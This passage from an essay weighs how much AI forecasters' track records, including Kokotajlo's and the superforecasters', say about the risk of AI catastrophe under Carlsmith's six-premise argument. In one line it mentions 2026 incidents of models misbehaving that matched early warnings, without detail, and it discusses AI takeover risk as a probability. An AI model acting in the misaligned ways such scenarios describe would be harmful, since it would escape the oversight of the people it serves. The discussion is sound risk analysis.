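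The forecasters' track record is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI keeps beating expectations. An investor who always expects shares to rise will look skilled in any year when they do. To show skill, forecasters also have to recognise when progress will disappoint. Greenblatt expected a smaller speed-up in AI research in 2026 than METR reported. Kokotajlo has changed his dates, and in November he wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Good forecasters do change their minds when they see new evidence, but nobody can check his new forecast yet.

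Such a record can settle little of the disagreement about catastrophe, because it bears mainly on the first of Carlsmith's six premises, that dangerously capable systems become feasible. The superforecasters who reviewed his report already gave that premise 80 percent. If Kokotajlo convinced them that it was certain, the product of their six probabilities would rise only from 0.21 to 0.26 percent. Carlsmith himself gave the premise 65 percent. Nearly all of the gap between his overall estimate and theirs comes from their different views on how hard alignment is, whether AI systems will cause enormous damage and whether people can recover.

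A record of predicting how models misbehave and how companies respond would be more relevant to those steps. The incidents of 2026 closely matched the early warnings Carlsmith had described, but he gave them no probability, so nobody can score his description as a forecast.

Agreement about catastrophe among people with good records is weaker evidence if they didn't reach their views separately. Mother Jones describes the groups that worry about AI takeover as a small world, and several of the best-known forecasters of AI progress belong to it. Five high estimates from them are much weaker evidence than five from strangers, and the same is true of low estimates from superforecasters.
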